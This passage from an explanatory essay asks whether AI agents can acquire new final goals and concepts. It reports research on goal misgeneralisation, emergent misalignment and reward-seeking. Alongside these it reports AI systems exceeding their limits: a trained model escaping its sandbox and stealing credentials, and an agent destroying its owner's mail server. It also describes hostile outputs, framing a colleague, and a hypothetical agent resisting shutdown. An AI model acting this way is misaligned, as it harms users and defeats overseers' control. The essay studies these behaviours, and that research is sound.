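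A better candidate would be a term the agent introduced for something hidden that would explain what it saw. One Eko agent came close when it noticed that the ring seemed to fly further than other objects and decided that the ring's stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The island has no aerodynamics, and the agent had compared throws that were not alike. It had posited an unobserved cause, as the nursemaid might posit loneliness, but it had borrowed the concept from human physics.

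It is very hard to show that a model trained on so much human writing did not get a concept from its training data. Researchers could remove one concept, such as symmetry, from the data, train a model on what remains, and see whether an agent built on that model came to describe and pursue symmetrical patterns. They would also have to show that the agent had not merely combined related concepts still in the data.

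The island study suggests a way to find out where such a concept was stored. Eko's underlying model doesn't change during a run, so anything the agent learns and keeps must be in its notes. One agent's notes described how to make extra cubes by smashing the rock. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique, the number of towers the agent built in an hour fell from six to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change significantly. They could do the same with a concept that an agent had invented. If erasing it stopped the agent from setting goals that used it, the notes had extended the range of goals the agent could set in practice. If the goals came back at once, the model could probably have produced them all along.

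## Final goals that arise in training

Habitats, Eko and the nursemaid have goals in a readable form, such as a program, a note or a filled-in template. Most current AI models have no explicit goal generator and no labelled store of goals. They consist of numerical weights, which developers adjust during training until the outputs score well. If training can leave a model pursuing something for its own sake, an agent could acquire a final goal that no designer's template describes.

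In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the network's weights so that whatever produced a high score becomes more likely to happen again. The network usually doesn't receive the reward as a description of what to achieve. If two goals call for the same actions in every training situation, an agent pursuing either one will earn the same scores, so the scores cannot favour one goal over the other. Which goal the agent acquires depends on what its network learns more easily, and nobody can tell from its behaviour which one it has until a situation arises in which the two goals call for different actions.

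### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the hazards competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

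In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified, even though the reward was correct throughout.

The agent often picked up the coin anyway, because the coin was in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small difference may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Anyone who looked only at the success rate could easily conclude that the agent was seeking coins but wasn't very good at it.

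More varied training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level. So this kind of network can learn to pursue the coin, but the original training made that unlikely.

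It is harder to say what the agent was pursuing instead, because its policy and its *critic*, the component that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, had learned different substitutes for the coin. The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was going to the wall or just moving right. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going. But the critic gave its highest estimate when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

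"Move right and avoid obstacles" may be a habit rather than a goal. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable a path is for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it is for a "device", which maps observations to actions by a fixed rule. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. One set of paths always led to the goal's old location, whatever the starting point, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent. Another set wandered at random unless it met a memorised route, and the test put that probability at 0.07.

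The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. It also needs a list of candidate goals. On the grid, the list had one goal for each accessible square. An observer using this test therefore has a fixed goal language too, and may mistake an agent for a device if its goal is not on the list.

The agent in another of their experiments resembles the nursemaid that kept area 4 half empty for no further reason. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, for example, the last five keys were useless, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys seems to have changed from a means into an end, though the agent may never have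 treated keys as a means and may simply have learned to approach them because doing so had always led to reward.

In both games, training produced a goal that nobody had specified, but this is weak evidence that an agent can acquire a new class of goals. Moving right was already one of the CoinRun agent's available actions, and the other agent had to recognise keys in order to open chests. At most, these agents acquired new final goals based on abilities they needed anyway.

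### Consistent preferences

Language models can describe far more goals than a game-playing agent can, so the question is whether training gives them any of those goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be scored as indifferent.

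They then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model's probability of preferring *x* to *y* is:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 76% of the time. If such a formula predicts the choices well, they are close to a single consistent ranking.

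The larger models' choices were consistent. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

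Newer models show the same consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects, and the fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. But it also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. Similarly, *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same dilemmas as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and found "strikingly divergent value tendencies" between the two formats.

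A consistent ranking doesn't require a goal. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), models had to choose the funnier of two jokes. A model could rank jokes consistently without aiming to bring about funny jokes. It may likewise rank outcomes by what people tend to write about them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more, and suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. The resemblance is compatible with acquired values, but also with shared knowledge of human opinion.

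Experiments that intervene inside the model provide stronger evidence. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in two models that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. When the researchers added this pattern while the model was reading about a task, the model became much more likely to carry out that task, so the pattern affects the choice and isn't just a by-product of it. Adding the pattern also worked when the model was playing other characters, and under an "evil" persona it made the model more evil. The pattern seems to measure how good something is by the current character's standards.

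In the terms used for the nursemaid, this is closer to assessment than to goal generation, because it affects which descriptors are selected after the prompt has supplied them. Experiments of this kind also cannot reveal a new class of goals, because the researchers write all the outcomes and the model can only rank them.

### Insecure code and villains

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's apparent values abruptly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.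 It suggested hiring a hitman to deal with an unwanted husband and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50%.

The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It did not occur when they trained on secure code, or when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The second case used the same insecure code, so the apparent intention behind it must matter.

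*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because predicting text requires it. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of the assistant being well-meaning rather than malicious start at 999 to 1, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely to slip in a security flaw. Three examples would make the odds roughly even, at 999 to 1,000. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would be equally likely to supply it, and the odds would stay at 999 to 1. Taken literally, this calculation would make malice practically certain long before 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o answered most of the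 questions harmlessly. Some of the probability may go to other characters, such as a careless programmer. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as updating on evidence.

There is good evidence that the villain persona existed in the model before the fine-tuning that brings it out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The component that most strongly pushed GPT-4o towards misalignment was already present before any assistant training. In the original training text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in four open models.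 Adjusting single components produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back nearly to normal. A search of a million web documents for text that activated these components found stories about villains and domination.

The change to the network can also be very small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix *W* as follows:

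*W*′*x* = *Wx* + (*a* · *x*)*b*

For any input *x*, the adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed pattern *b*. Later layers may process that pattern in complicated ways, but the adapter doesn't change those layers, so they must already have been able to do so before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could even use a model's internal responses to test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, to predict how badly it would answer them afterwards.

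Other parts of the model seem to survive training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adding a pattern for honesty extracted from the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. The pattern still had an effect in the fine-tuned model, though it was not enough to undo the training.

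Emergent misalignment therefore mostly activates something the model already represents, and it is doubtful whether that something is a goal. A model that praises tyranny in one answer and recommends dangerous doses of medicine in another need not be working towards anything. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". But a villain in a story does have goals, and a model that plays one for long enough, with tools to act, might carry out a villain's plans.

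Later training does add something. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the internal features it examined were specific to the trained assistant. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a harmless task and a plan to poison a water supply. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many such pairs, the version that had only learned to predict text usually gave both results about equal probability. The trained model's preference extended to text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only predicts what comes next.

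### Doing what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning on difficult tasks may produce something more like a goal. Models trained this way sometimes discover *reward hacks*, ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model could learn each hack as a separate trick, or it could learn a general aim of scoring well with whatever grades it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for the general aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward one style of Python code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They gave a second copy the opposite information. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy uses the first style minus the rate at which the second copy does. If the first copy uses it in 90% of its programs and the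 second in 20%, the gap is 70 points. If beliefs about what the grader rewards don't affect the model's choice of style, the gap should be about 0.

The gap tended to grow during a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It also grew, from 33 to 86 points on one measure, when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. Whether the late o3 version broke an explicit promise also depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or finishing the task.

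A fixed habit can't easily explain these results, because the behaviour changes when the belief does. The goal "Do whatever the grader here rewards" works like one of the nursemaid's templates, with a gap that the model fills from its beliefs about the situation. An agent with this one final goal could show many new goals without needing a second class of goal.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied such a goal in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* by training a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never attempted an unauthorised attack. But where there was no clear grader, the new model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that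 it sought reward beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself.

Other models do not follow this pattern reliably. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce earlier Anthropic results with open models. When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most settings, but they became misaligned inconsistently. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one test, but its average across the tests was only 12.8%. The largest model, gpt-oss-120b, hardly changed after learning from such prompts. Two models had also become more misaligned just from training on synthetic documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning, so the hacking can't be the whole cause.

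*RL creates split personas* proposes instead that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. The model would then have a collection of personas, each triggered by particular cues, rather than a single aim of pleasing graders. In the discussion of *RL creates split personas*, one commenter suggests training a model to behave in some specific way and, if it learns to reason about that behaviour in terms of a grader, asking it to explain what the grader wants. If the model named the behaviour, this would suggest that it actually uses the concept of the grader's wishes.

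Even a model that clearly seeks reward may not want it for its own sake. It might seek reward to keep developers from changing another of its goals, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish these two motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the confident description of o3 as a model that simply wants reward on the current task, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

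Reward-seeking is still the best candidate here for a final goal that training installed, but it is a poor candidate for a new class of goals because graders, examinations and cheating are all familiar from human writing. Marks and colleagues describe a more novel possibility, in which developers train a model to keep users engaged and it learns to switch to another character whenever a user loses interest. The switching would keep users engaged even though none of the characters would have that as a goal. This is only a thought experiment, and even there the aim comes fairly directly from the reward.

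### What a fixed goal language would guarantee

One response to the risk that training will install final goals nobody chose is to give an agent a fixed, explicit goal language. The nursemaid, for example, has no predicate for its own survival, so none of its generators can make survival a final goal. Engineers could also inspect such a system. According to the survey *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), an explicit ontology can record where each goal came from, who authorised it and what would count as completing it, which makes unauthorised changes detectable. The survey adds that an ontology cannot determine which values a system should adopt.

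The guarantee holds only if the descriptors control the agent's behaviour. If every coin in training was at the right-hand end, a learned policy given the descriptor "reach the coin" may run to the right regardless of the descriptor. A fixed goal language limits which goals can appear on the list, but the policy may have learned an aim that isn't on it.

The limit also rules out few goals if the language is rich. Reward programs can describe any computable goal, including most of those an engineer would want to exclude. A poorer language excludes more, but it also excludes good goals. For example, a nursemaid that cannot represent loneliness can't aim to make babies lonely or to avoid doing so.

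Limiting an agent's final goals also doesn't limit the means it uses to pursue them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had agreed to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. To do so, it destroyed its own mail server, which also left its owner without email, although it could have asked the person to change their password. Most designers would allow the goal of keeping a secret. Similarly, a nursemaid with no final goal of surviving might resist being switched off because it can't rescue babies while it is off. A designer could prevent this plan by leaving the nursemaid's own operation out of its planning vocabulary too. But then the nursemaid couldn't foresee harm to anything else missing from that vocabulary, and so couldn't avoid it.

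Even if an agent's goal language never changes, its goals can also become unclear when its model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states of the world satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

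De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. Let *U* assign a value to each state in the old model, and let φ map each state in the new model to a state, or a mixture of states, in the old one. The agent can then value a new state *s* at *U*(φ(*s*)), averaging if φ(*s*) is a mixture. De Blanc chooses φ, along with a map in the other direction, so that translating between the models preserves their predictions of the agent's observations and the effects of its actions as closely as possible.

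In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that there are five positions. The best map that de Blanc's program found matches each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It splits the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The goal therefore becomes standing at the new right-hand end, which is surely what the designer wanted.

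Now suppose the goal had been to stand in the third position. Under the same map, the new fourth position has a value of 1 and the new third has a value of about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct only if the designer meant "one step from the right-hand end" rather than "two steps from the left-hand end". As with the coin and the end of the level, the two goals led to the same place in training. They now lead to different places, and nothing in the agent's original goal determines which one to keep.

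De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. One way to avoid the problem is to define goals in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc objects that designers care about the world outside, and that an agent whose goal is a reward signal may seek to manipulate the signal. Another way is to freeze the world model along with the goal language. The agent's goals would then keep their meaning, but if it had modeled a corridor as having four positions, it would keep planning for four even after finding a fifth.

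## The argument that no basic concept can be learned

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people cannot learn basic concepts. If his argument works, it applies to any learner, including an artificial agent whose engineers chose not to freeze its goal language. An engineer could still give the agent new basic concepts, but the agent could never learn one.

### Learning what a flurg is

In this debate, a concept is a mental representation that people use to think about something. Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so DOG is the concept of a dog. A primitive concept has no other concepts as parts.

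Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, illustrates Fodor's argument with an experiment in which someone learns the invented concept FLURG. The experimenter shows the learner cards with coloured shapes and says which are flurgs. A yellow square isn't a flurg, but a green circle is. Eventually the learner works out that a flurg is anything green or triangular.

Suppose the learner considers only whether a shape is green and whether it is a triangle. That gives four kinds of shape, and a concept can include or exclude each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidates. The yellow square eliminates half of them and the green circle half of the rest, which leaves four. If a yellow triangle is a flurg, only two candidates remain, "green or triangular" and "green or triangular but not both". The learner can decide between them by finding out whether a green triangle is a flurg.

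The learner has found out what "flurg" means, but could already build all 16 candidates from GREEN, TRIANGULAR, "and", "or" and "not" before seeing the first card. The cards showed which candidate was right and could not have added another.

Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) generalises from cases like this:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what falls under it and test them against evidence.
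2. A learner can form a hypothesis only if it can already express that hypothesis.
3. The correct hypothesis about a primitive concept has to express what the concept expresses. No combination of other concepts does that, so the hypothesis must contain the concept itself.
4. A learner therefore cannot learn a primitive concept without already having it.

It follows that learning cannot increase what a mind can express. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this to programming in Python, where no program will enable the language to express something it couldn't express before. This is the closure argument, except that Fodor's first premise is supposed to show that learning cannot add primitives or rules.

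Fodor's reason for the first premise is that learning has to involve evidence. If a pill gave somebody a knowledge of Latin, that person would have acquired Latin without learning it. When people learn, their experience supports what they come to believe, and Fodor thought that only hypothesis testing could explain this. In the Cognitive Science Society symposium transcript *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), he calls the premise "non-negotiable" and says that every theory of induction is some version of it.

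### Why definitions do not help much

The 1975 argument leaves room for a mild view in which only a small stock of concepts is innate. On this view, people build nearly all their concepts from that stock and can learn them the way they learn FLURG. David Hume and other empiricists thought the stock consisted of sensory concepts. BACHELOR seems to be built from simpler concepts, since a bachelor is an unmarried man.

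Very few concepts can be defined the way BACHELOR can. For example, painting something can't just mean covering its surface with paint. Fodor pointed out in 1981 that when Michelangelo dipped his brush in the paint, he covered its surface but didn't paint the brush. Fodor reviewed many attempted definitions and concluded that nearly all of them fail, except those of technical terms such as "prime number". Rule and Piantadosi agree that the search for definitions has had little success.

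Psychologists have suggested that a concept is a *prototype*, a summary of what typical examples are like. Fodor objected that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. People can work out what BROWN COW means from BROWN and COW, but the typical brown thing and the typical cow don't determine the typical brown cow. He concluded in 1981 that most concepts expressed by a single word, including CARBURETTOR, are primitive, so nobody learns them. He added that he didn't expect readers to be convinced and was not convinced himself.

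At the 2005 symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler argued for a smaller set of innate concepts. On her account, infants notice that some things start moving by themselves, move rhythmically and respond to other things at a distance, and this gives them a first concept of ANIMAL. They acquire DOG later, as they learn to distinguish kinds of animal. Mandler thought that about 30 spatial primitives might be enough to start with. Fodor replied that an infant who divides animals into those that bark and those that don't must already have the concept BARKS. Mandler's proposal might greatly reduce the number of innate primitives, but it doesn't explain how anyone could learn a new one.

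Fodor later decided that even BACHELOR is unlearnable. To test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, a learner has to think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has the concept BACHELOR. The same argument applies to FLURG. Fodor made this argument at the symposium and again in *LOT 2* (2008), where he rejected the idea of concept learning as confused.

The 2008 version of the argument depends on counting any thought that uses a concept as proof that the thinker has it. In 1981, Fodor had considered a mind that can use a complex concept in a hypothesis before it can use the concept in memory or reasoning. If minds work like that, testing the hypothesis could make the concept available to the rest of thought, and it would be reasonable to call that learning. The 2008 version rules this out because it implies that a mind already has the concept when it forms the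 hypothesis.

Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts after birth without learning them, as a duckling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees. In his 2008 proposal, a person learns what typical examples of something are like, and then the brain produces the concept by a process that psychology can't explain. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, argue that this biological account is unworkable and that Fodor has not shown that concept learning is impossible.

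Fodor raised a problem for accounts of this kind. If experience merely triggers a concept, without serving as evidence for it, it is odd that people acquire the concept DOORKNOB from doorknobs and not from giraffes. Hypothesis testing would explain the match, because doorknobs are good evidence about doorknobs. Japola-DesVergnes adds that an innate mechanism for producing concepts doesn't require innate concepts, just as a camera has a built-in mechanism for taking pictures but no built-in pictures. Fodor's critics therefore need a process that responds to the right experiences and produces a new primitive concept without testing hypotheses about it.

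### How children learn to count

The psychologist Susan Carey believes that children go through such a process when they learn to count. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011), she describes three abilities that contribute to it. Infants can keep track of up to three objects by using one mental symbol for each. They can also compare the sizes of larger groups, but only approximately, so they can't tell 10 from 11. As they learn to talk, they pick up grammatical distinctions such as singular and plural. None of these abilities lets them represent exactly seven.

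Carey calls the process *Quinian bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It starts with symbols that have little or no meaning and gives them meaning by matching their structure to something the learner already understands:

1. Around the age of two, the child memorises the counting words in order. At first, "one, two, three, four" means no more to the child than "a, b, c, d".
2. The child learns what "one" means and, seven to nine months later, what "two" means. "Three" and then "four" follow. Carey suggests that the child remembers a model set for each word and applies the word to any group that matches it one for one.
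3. The child notices that counting three things ends on "three", which is also the child's word for a group of that size.
4. The child connects two orders. The next word in the list goes with a group that has one more thing in it. By extending this pattern beyond "four", the child gives meanings to "five", "six" and "seven".

The whole process takes about a year and a half after the child has learned to recite the list. During that time, children who understand only the first few number words fail many different tasks. A child who understands only "one" and "two" cannot produce a group of five, estimate the size of a larger group, or say what happens when somebody adds one object to five. Studies of speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language with no counting words, and of deaf people with no access to a count list found no signs of exact concepts for larger numbers in either group.

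A parrot provides more direct evidence against the first premise. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) describes work with Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg had trained for over 30 years. Alex could say how many objects were in a group of up to six and name the plastic numerals 1 to 6. Pepperberg taught him names for 7 and 8, which took about a year. She then taught him that 7 is bigger than 6, and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had used either name for a group of objects.

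The first time someone asked Alex how many treats were in a group of seven, he answered correctly. For eight, he said "seven" and then corrected himself. When researchers showed him groups of six to ten blocks and asked which colour had seven or eight, he got 11 of 12 questions right. He received no feedback, so he was not testing hypotheses against it. Carey points out that his guess was bold, since "seven" could have meant any number above six. Alex shows that an animal can extend a number system without seeing examples of the new numbers, though one bird with decades of training is limited evidence about children.

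### Did the child have the concept all along?

The philosopher Georges Rey objects that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power that Carey uses it to explain. Rey (2014) argues in *Innate and Learned* that a child has to understand an analogy to use it. Four examples also fit infinitely many patterns, including one in which the counting words start again from one after every sixth word. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things that people examine before some future date and to blue things that they do not examine by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Rey infers that a child who settles on the right pattern must already have been able to express it.

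Rey distinguishes possessing a concept from being able to use it now. In his view, the child possesses SEVEN from the start, in the sense that the child's primitives can express it, and bootstrapping lets the child use it. He accepts that bootstrapping may be real learning and that it increases the child's working powers. But it does not change the child's expressive power, which was Fodor's concern.

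Carey replies that possession in this sense is "unproblematic, but empty", because even the most extreme opponent of nativism agrees that people have the potential to acquire the concepts they eventually acquire. She also argues that the child can draw the analogy by comparing groups of one, two, three and four, which young children can do, without a general concept of "one more". As for grue, she argues that the memorised list and the small groups suggest one particular continuation, so the child doesn't choose from an infinite list of patterns.

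A computer model shows in detail what Rey's alternative would look like. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi and two colleagues built a program that learned the meanings of "one" to "ten" by testing more than 11,000 hypotheses formed from 15 primitives. These included concepts for exactly one, two, three and four things, and the program could define a function in terms of itself. Like children, it learned the first few number words one at a time and then suddenly learned the general rule. If children start with similar primitives, they can construct SEVEN much as the flurg learner constructs "green or triangular".

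Carey answers that nobody has shown that young children have those logical resources. Alex could not have used the model's method, because he had never learned a count list or heard "seven" paired with seven things. However, she concedes that very little is known about children's innate logic, and that she would withdraw her claim about expressive power if researchers found that this logic could express arithmetic.

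The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke doubts the bootstrapping story for a different reason. In a commentary on Carey's *Précis*, she argues that people who memorise a list often can't use its order. Americans who know their national anthem by heart may have to recite it to find out whether "stripes" comes before "gleaming". She thinks children may instead combine their exact sense of small groups with their approximate sense of larger ones, which would make number concepts new combinations of old ones, as Fodor supposed.

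Counting tasks give good evidence that children become able to think something they couldn't think before. The tasks do not measure the facts about children's logic that determine whether their earlier concepts could have expressed it in principle.

### A new concept at first sight

Some concepts are much easier to learn. Carey compares learning them to how indigo buntings, which are migratory, learn to find north. The stars near the pole change over many thousands of years, so the birds could not have evolved an innate picture of the right ones. Instead, nestlings watch the night sky turn and remember the stars at its centre. When researchers put nestlings in a planetarium and turned the sky around a different point, the birds later treated that point as north. Carey says this learning isn't hypothesis testing, because the birds never consider alternatives and choose among them.

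People may acquire concepts of natural kinds in a similar way. In another commentary on Carey, Margolis and Laurence propose that when someone encounters a new animal, their mind creates a new symbol. The mind links this symbol to a description of how the animal looks and to a disposition to assume that something deeper makes it the kind of animal it is. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can then wonder what kangaroos eat, and can later discover that the first one was atypical. The description helps to pick out kangaroos but doesn't define them.

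A follower of Fodor could object that KANGAROO is just a combination of old concepts, such as "the same kind of animal as that one". *The origins of concepts* (Weiskopf, 2008) gives an example that helps answer this objection. Suppose somebody uses the description "the thing I had for lunch" to introduce the concept SANDWICH. If that person has pizza tomorrow, the description will apply to pizza, but SANDWICH will still apply only to sandwiches. So a description can introduce a concept without having the same meaning as the concept.

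These mechanisms resemble the nursemaid's templates in that the bunting has a prepared use for whatever it learns about north, and people have a prepared way of thinking about any kind of animal. Carey acknowledges this and says that only bootstrapping creates new roles for concepts as well as new concepts. But a new animal concept does more than a baby's name in a template because it is a predicate, which a person can combine with other predicates and apply to animals nobody has met.

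In the symposium abstracts *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi, Snedeker and colleagues, 2005), the psychologist Alison Gopnik points to another source of concepts. Some algorithms infer from patterns in data that an unobserved cause must exist, and Gopnik reports that children and adults make similar inferences. The evidence can justify a new concept before the learner knows anything about the cause except its effects. The learner may well be testing the hypothesis that some hidden cause exists, but that hypothesis doesn't already contain the concept of the particular cause.

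Shea (2011), in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content*, identifies an assumption behind Fodor's first premise. Psychologists often explain a thought by showing that it makes sense in light of other thoughts. For example, someone takes an umbrella because they believe it is raining and want to stay dry. Fodor assumed that a psychological account of concept learning would have to work like that. Shea argues that Carey's account of how children learn the concept "one" does not. At first, the word is only a sound to the child, and the mental symbol for a single object represents that object and not the number one. But both tend to occur when there is exactly one thing, so the child comes to associate them. The combination then represents the number, although neither part did.

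On Shea's account, the child's experience explains why the word acquires this meaning rather than another, whereas a blow to the head would not. Fodor could still deny that this process is learning, but he would then have to accept that experience can systematically add primitives to a mind, which is most of what his opponents wanted to establish.

Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard make a more general objection. Long ago, nothing on Earth represented anything, so representations must have arisen from something that wasn't a representation. If evolution could do this, they ask, why couldn't a similar process happen while a child develops? They direct the question at Carey too, because she also starts from an innate stock of representations. The objection works against anyone who thinks new primitives are impossible in principle. It is much weaker as an account of child development, since a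 child doesn't have the billions of years or enormous populations that evolution had.

### A mind that can already express everything

Piantadosi returned to the problem in 2025 with Joshua Rule. They accept more of Fodor's argument than most critics do. They agree that learning cannot increase what a person can express in principle, but they think this is because people already have the greatest possible expressive power.

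A system is *universal* if it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal. Alan Turing based his model of computation on a person working with pencil and paper, and people can learn general-purpose programming languages and reason about what programs will do. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express all of them. Adding a primitive might make some concepts easier to express, but it could not make any new ones expressible.

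The evidence for universality is weaker than its proponents suggest. Some universal machines follow fewer than two dozen rules, and much of their power comes from an unlimited tape. A person can run such a machine by hand, which shows that a person with unlimited paper is universal, but that doesn't mean they can use every computation as a concept. Universality also can't make up for a missing sense, just as it couldn't for reward programs.

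Real minds also have limited memory. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine no more than five symbols at a time, so it can't express a thought that needs six. If it combines three symbols and names the result, then does the same with the other three, it can express the thought with two names. They call this *chunking*. One round of naming allows thoughts built from up to 25 of the original symbols, and a second round allows up to 125. For a mind with such a limit, names like those in a program library extend what it can express, as well as abbreviating it.

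Fodor knew that memory limits matter in practice but considered them theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi respond that his argument then applies to no actual person, because it requires a learner with unlimited memory and a limited stock of primitives. People have very limited memory and, if they are universal, primitives that can express anything.

### Concepts with parts that are not concepts

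Fodor's 1981 conclusion also depends on most concepts having no parts. Rule and Piantadosi point out that even if DACHSHUND is not made of simpler concepts, it could be made of parts that are not concepts. A computer, for example, stores a letter as a string of bits, which are not letters. A system called Rule 110 consists of a row of black and white squares and eight simple rules that determine each square's next colour. With the right starting row, it can carry out any computation, so if DACHSHUND is a computation, some pattern of squares expresses it. A learner could therefore form hypotheses from parts that are not concepts and acquire a concept that is new to it.

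Rule and Piantadosi's reply requires a concept's parts to contribute to its meaning, much as each step of a program contributes to what the program computes. By contrast, the bits that encode "A" distinguish it from "B", but no single bit contributes to what the letter stands for. Fodor could likewise agree that the brain has a code for DACHSHUND and deny that the parts of the code have any bearing on the concept's meaning. Rule and Piantadosi leave the question of what the required parts are in people to future research. They also acknowledge that their reply doesn't answer the 2008 argument, which applies to complex concepts as well.

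### Having a concept by degrees

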